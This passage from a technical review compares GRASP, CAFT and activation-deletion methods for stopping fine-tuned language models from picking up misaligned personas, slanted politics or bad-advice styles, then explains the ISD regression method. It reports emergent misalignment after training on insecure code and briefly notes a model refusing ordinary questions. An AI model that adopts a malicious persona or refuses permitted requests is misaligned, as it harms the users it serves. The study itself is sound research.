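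GRASP with three epochs had the best combination of results. Measured from the original model's 39.9% rate of vulnerable code, it kept 97% of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 83% and 88% for the two versions of CAFT. Part of this advantage may come from longer training, since after two epochs GRASP wrote less vulnerable code than CAFT with the sparse autoencoder. The difference in misalignment between GRASP and CAFT with PCA is also small, since 0.5% of 800 answers is four.

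The comparison with v-ref shows that freezing the wrong direction may only delay the problem. Misalignment returned in the second epoch, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute to the model learning new directions for the same character. Nadaf describes similar failures of methods that penalize an unwanted trait during training. In one case the model represented the trait in other directions, and in another misalignment returned in a second epoch.

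The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. The goal was for the model to learn this style for medical questions without becoming misaligned elsewhere. Two of the baselines took their direction from the same first fine-tune as GRASP, but deleted that direction from the activations, either during a second fine-tune or only when the model was answering. Adherence, scored from 0 to 5, measures how closely the medical answers match the style of the training data.

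| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Deletion during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Deletion when answering | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

Deletion when answering had the lowest misalignment, but it damaged the medical task and made the model refuse 65 of the 800 general questions. GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold with no loss of adherence. Deletion during fine-tuning had clearly higher adherence than GRASP, and the difference in misalignment between the two is uncertain (about four answers against ten).

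In the third experiment, the spurious feature was a political slant. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, of which 70% leaned right and 30% were neutral. They then had it write about other political topics and scored each text as 0 for left, 0.5 for neutral or mixed, and 1 for right. They also rated the substance of its financial advice from 0 to 5.

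| Method | Political score | Financial substance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Deletion during fine-tuning | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Deletion when answering | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP cut the rightward drift from 0.137 to 0.061, and the model trained with it gave the best financial advice of the fine-tuned models. But fine-tuning made the advice much worse in every case, so there was no improvement on the task for GRASP to preserve. Any method that kept the model closer to the original would probably have improved both scores. An ordinary fine-tune with a smaller update would be a useful control. The insecure-code experiment is less open to this objection, because the model trained with GRASP learned the new task almost completely.

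### Is the dominant direction really spurious?

GRASP always finds a largest direction, whether or not it is spurious. If the task contributed one direction of strength 10 and the spurious feature one of strength 3, GRASP would freeze the task direction. The user cannot calculate the theoretical bound to check for this, because finding ᾱ and μ_T requires first separating the task from the spurious feature.

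Gilligan-Lee and colleagues support the premise by arguing that the spurious feature is surprising. The original model already has some programming ability, but no basis for assuming that every piece of code comes from a malicious author. Safety training has also lowered the probability it assigns to such an author. Learning the association should therefore produce large gradients in a consistent direction. The educational framing makes the association less surprising, which would explain why Betley and colleagues saw little misalignment with it.

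ISR and similar methods compare environments. GRASP instead uses the original model in place of a second environment, since that model's weights reflect the broader data it learned from. But the difference between the original and fine-tuned models includes everything the model learned from the new data, such as the task, writing style and format. GRASP relies only on its assumptions about size and complexity to separate out the spurious part.

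The singular values offer limited support for these assumptions. The largest was on average 2.3 times the second in the medical experiment and 2.8 times in the political one. Later values declined smoothly. One direction stood out, but a common writing style could also produce this pattern.

The gap was also too small for a strong guarantee. With k = 1 and the noise included in ε, the theoretical bound is 1 − 2ε, and the largest singular value must be at least (1 − ε)/ε times the second. A ratio of 2.3 therefore means that ε is at least 0.30, so the theorem can't guarantee an alignment above 0.39. The true alignment may be higher, but the evidence for that has to come from freezing the direction. The insecure-code experiment provides good evidence, because misalignment disappeared and the model still performed the task.

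Nadaf's measurements raise doubts about how general the premise is. The first training step on insecure code pushed the 14-billion-parameter model towards misaligned answers only about 7% more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. Ordinary chat data pointed in that direction more strongly than either kind of code. After longer training, the model trained with the educational framing gave at least as many misaligned answers as the one trained without it. These results measure the effect on answers, not the size of the gradient, but they don't suggest that the malicious character dominated the update.

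Nadaf also projected the persona subspace out of the weight gradients instead of the activations. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection, which shows that a subspace that works for deletion can be the wrong one for freezing. The persona component that Nadaf removed from a finished fine-tune's weight changes made up only 0.3% of their total size. The gradient result doesn't refute GRASP, which chooses its directions from the weight changes themselves.

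A closer comparison to GRASP used an eight-dimensional subspace built from the weight changes of three finished fine-tunes. Blocking weight changes in this subspace during training reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers more than blocking them in a random subspace did. However, the share of answers judged misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much less able to portray a bad character on request.

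### Re-estimating the unstable part

If labels from the new environment are available, the model can keep using an unstable subspace and update its weights. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, propose a method (ISD) that does this for linear predictions over time. Their model is

Y_t = X_tᵀβ_t + ε_t,

where the noise ε_t has mean zero for any given X_t. Both the weights β_t and the covariance matrix of the features can change over time. (They write the weights with the letter γ.)

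ISD divides the space of features into two perpendicular subspaces. In the invariant subspace, the weights stay constant. In the residual subspace, they can change in any way, suddenly or gradually. This gives

β_t = β_inv + δ_t,

where β_inv is the constant part and δ_t lies in the residual subspace. The features' projections onto the two subspaces must be uncorrelated at every time, so that each part of β_t can be fitted separately.

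The guarantees assume that the data determine the division uniquely and that the division remains valid in the future. The first assumption holds if the covariance matrix has distinct eigenvalues at one or more times in the past. The second requires that directions with constant weights in the past keep those weights, and that the two subspaces stay uncorrelated.

ISD estimates the two parts in five steps:

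1. Divide the historical data into time windows, and estimate the features' covariance matrix and the regression weights in each.
2. Find one rotation of the features that makes all the covariance matrices approximately block-diagonal. Features in different blocks are then nearly uncorrelated in every window.
3. Test whether the weights in each block stay constant. The constant blocks form the invariant subspace, and the others form the residual subspace.
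4. Estimate β_inv by least squares on all the historical data, using only the invariant subspace.
5. Subtract its predictions from recent labels, and fit δ_t to what is left, using only the residual subspace.

In step 3, the method tests a block by predicting the label with the block's average weights and measuring the correlation between these predictions and their errors. In an invariant block, this correlation is zero at all times. A predictor with this property never does worse than predicting the label's mean.

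The two-feature example shows what the covariance condition requires. Assume all the variables are normally distributed, so the linear model holds at every time. If the features always shift together but by varying amounts, ISD finds that the weight along (1, 1) changes and the weight along (1, −1) is always zero. Without new labels, it ignores both features, as deletion does, but with them it re-estimates only one weight. If only the first feature shifts, ISD keeps the weight of 0.6 on the second.

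But suppose the features shift together in some periods and only the first shifts in others. Then no single rotation keeps the blocks uncorrelated at all times, so the whole plane becomes one block with changing weights. ISD restricts covariances between subspaces but not within them, so it still makes an assumption about the shift's shape, though a weaker one.

### What the division gains

Without recent labels, ISD predicts with β_inv alone. Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that this is worst-case optimal if δ_t can be anything in the residual subspace. This resembles deleting the residual subspace, except that the true weights there may be large, so the prediction can miss much of the label's variation.

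With recent labels, the benefit comes from having fewer weights to estimate. Let p be the number of features, m the number of recent examples and σ² the noise variance. In the worst case, any method that uses only the recent data has an expected squared prediction error, beyond the noise, of at least σ²p/m. For ISD, the corresponding error is of order

σ²(d_inv/n + d_res/m),

where d_inv and d_res are the dimensions of the two subspaces and n is the number of historical examples. (The noise variance can also differ between the two periods.) With ten features, three residual dimensions, 20 recent examples and a noise variance of 0.64, the lower bound is 0.32. With a long history, the error for ISD would be about 0.10 if the constants in its bound are close to 1. But the theorem assumes that the subspaces are already known, so it leaves out the error from estimating them.

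In simulations with these dimensions, Lazzaretto and colleagues used between 500 and 6,000 historical examples, then moved the changing weights outside their historical range. With a long enough history, the estimated β_inv still explained part of the label's variance. Least squares on the historical data and the maximin method, which optimizes the worst performance seen in the past, both did worse than predicting the mean. With a short history, ISD sometimes included unstable directions in the invariant subspace.

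With 6,000 historical examples and only 15 or 20 recent ones, ISD adapted better than least squares fitted to the recent data alone. With 100 recent examples, the two methods were about equal. When the subspaces were known exactly, ISD always did better. As long as there are more recent examples than residual dimensions, ISD can also work with fewer recent examples than features, where ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

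The test on real data used a light tunnel, the kind of apparatus Berarducci and colleagues also used. A coloured light source shone through two polarizing filters onto an infrared sensor, and two small LEDs beyond the filters added more light. Turning the filters changed the effect of the coloured source but not the effect of the LEDs. The method had to predict the sensor reading without knowing the filters' angle. The first 7,000 observations were used as history and the last 1,000 as the test.

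| Predictor | Variance explained, history | Variance explained, test |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 55.8% | −1,070.3% |
| Maximin | 47.7% | −219.4% |
| ISD, invariant part only | 1.9% | 6.2% |

A negative value means the predictor did worse than a constant. Only ISD remained useful, but it explained little of the variation because the unstable coloured source accounted for most of it.

ISD found only one invariant dimension, mostly made up of the first LED, although one would expect from the physics that both LEDs belong to the invariant subspace. In the historical data, the brightness of the second LED had a correlation of −0.11 with the brightness of the coloured source, which violates the requirement that the two subspaces be uncorrelated. A feature can therefore have a constant effect on the label and still end up partly in the residual subspace.

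Lazzaretto and colleagues then used the eight most recent labelled observations to update the residual part. This gave the best predictions, but they were only slightly better than those of least squares on the same eight observations. Only one of the three dimensions was invariant, so ISD still had to estimate two weights, compared with three for least squares.
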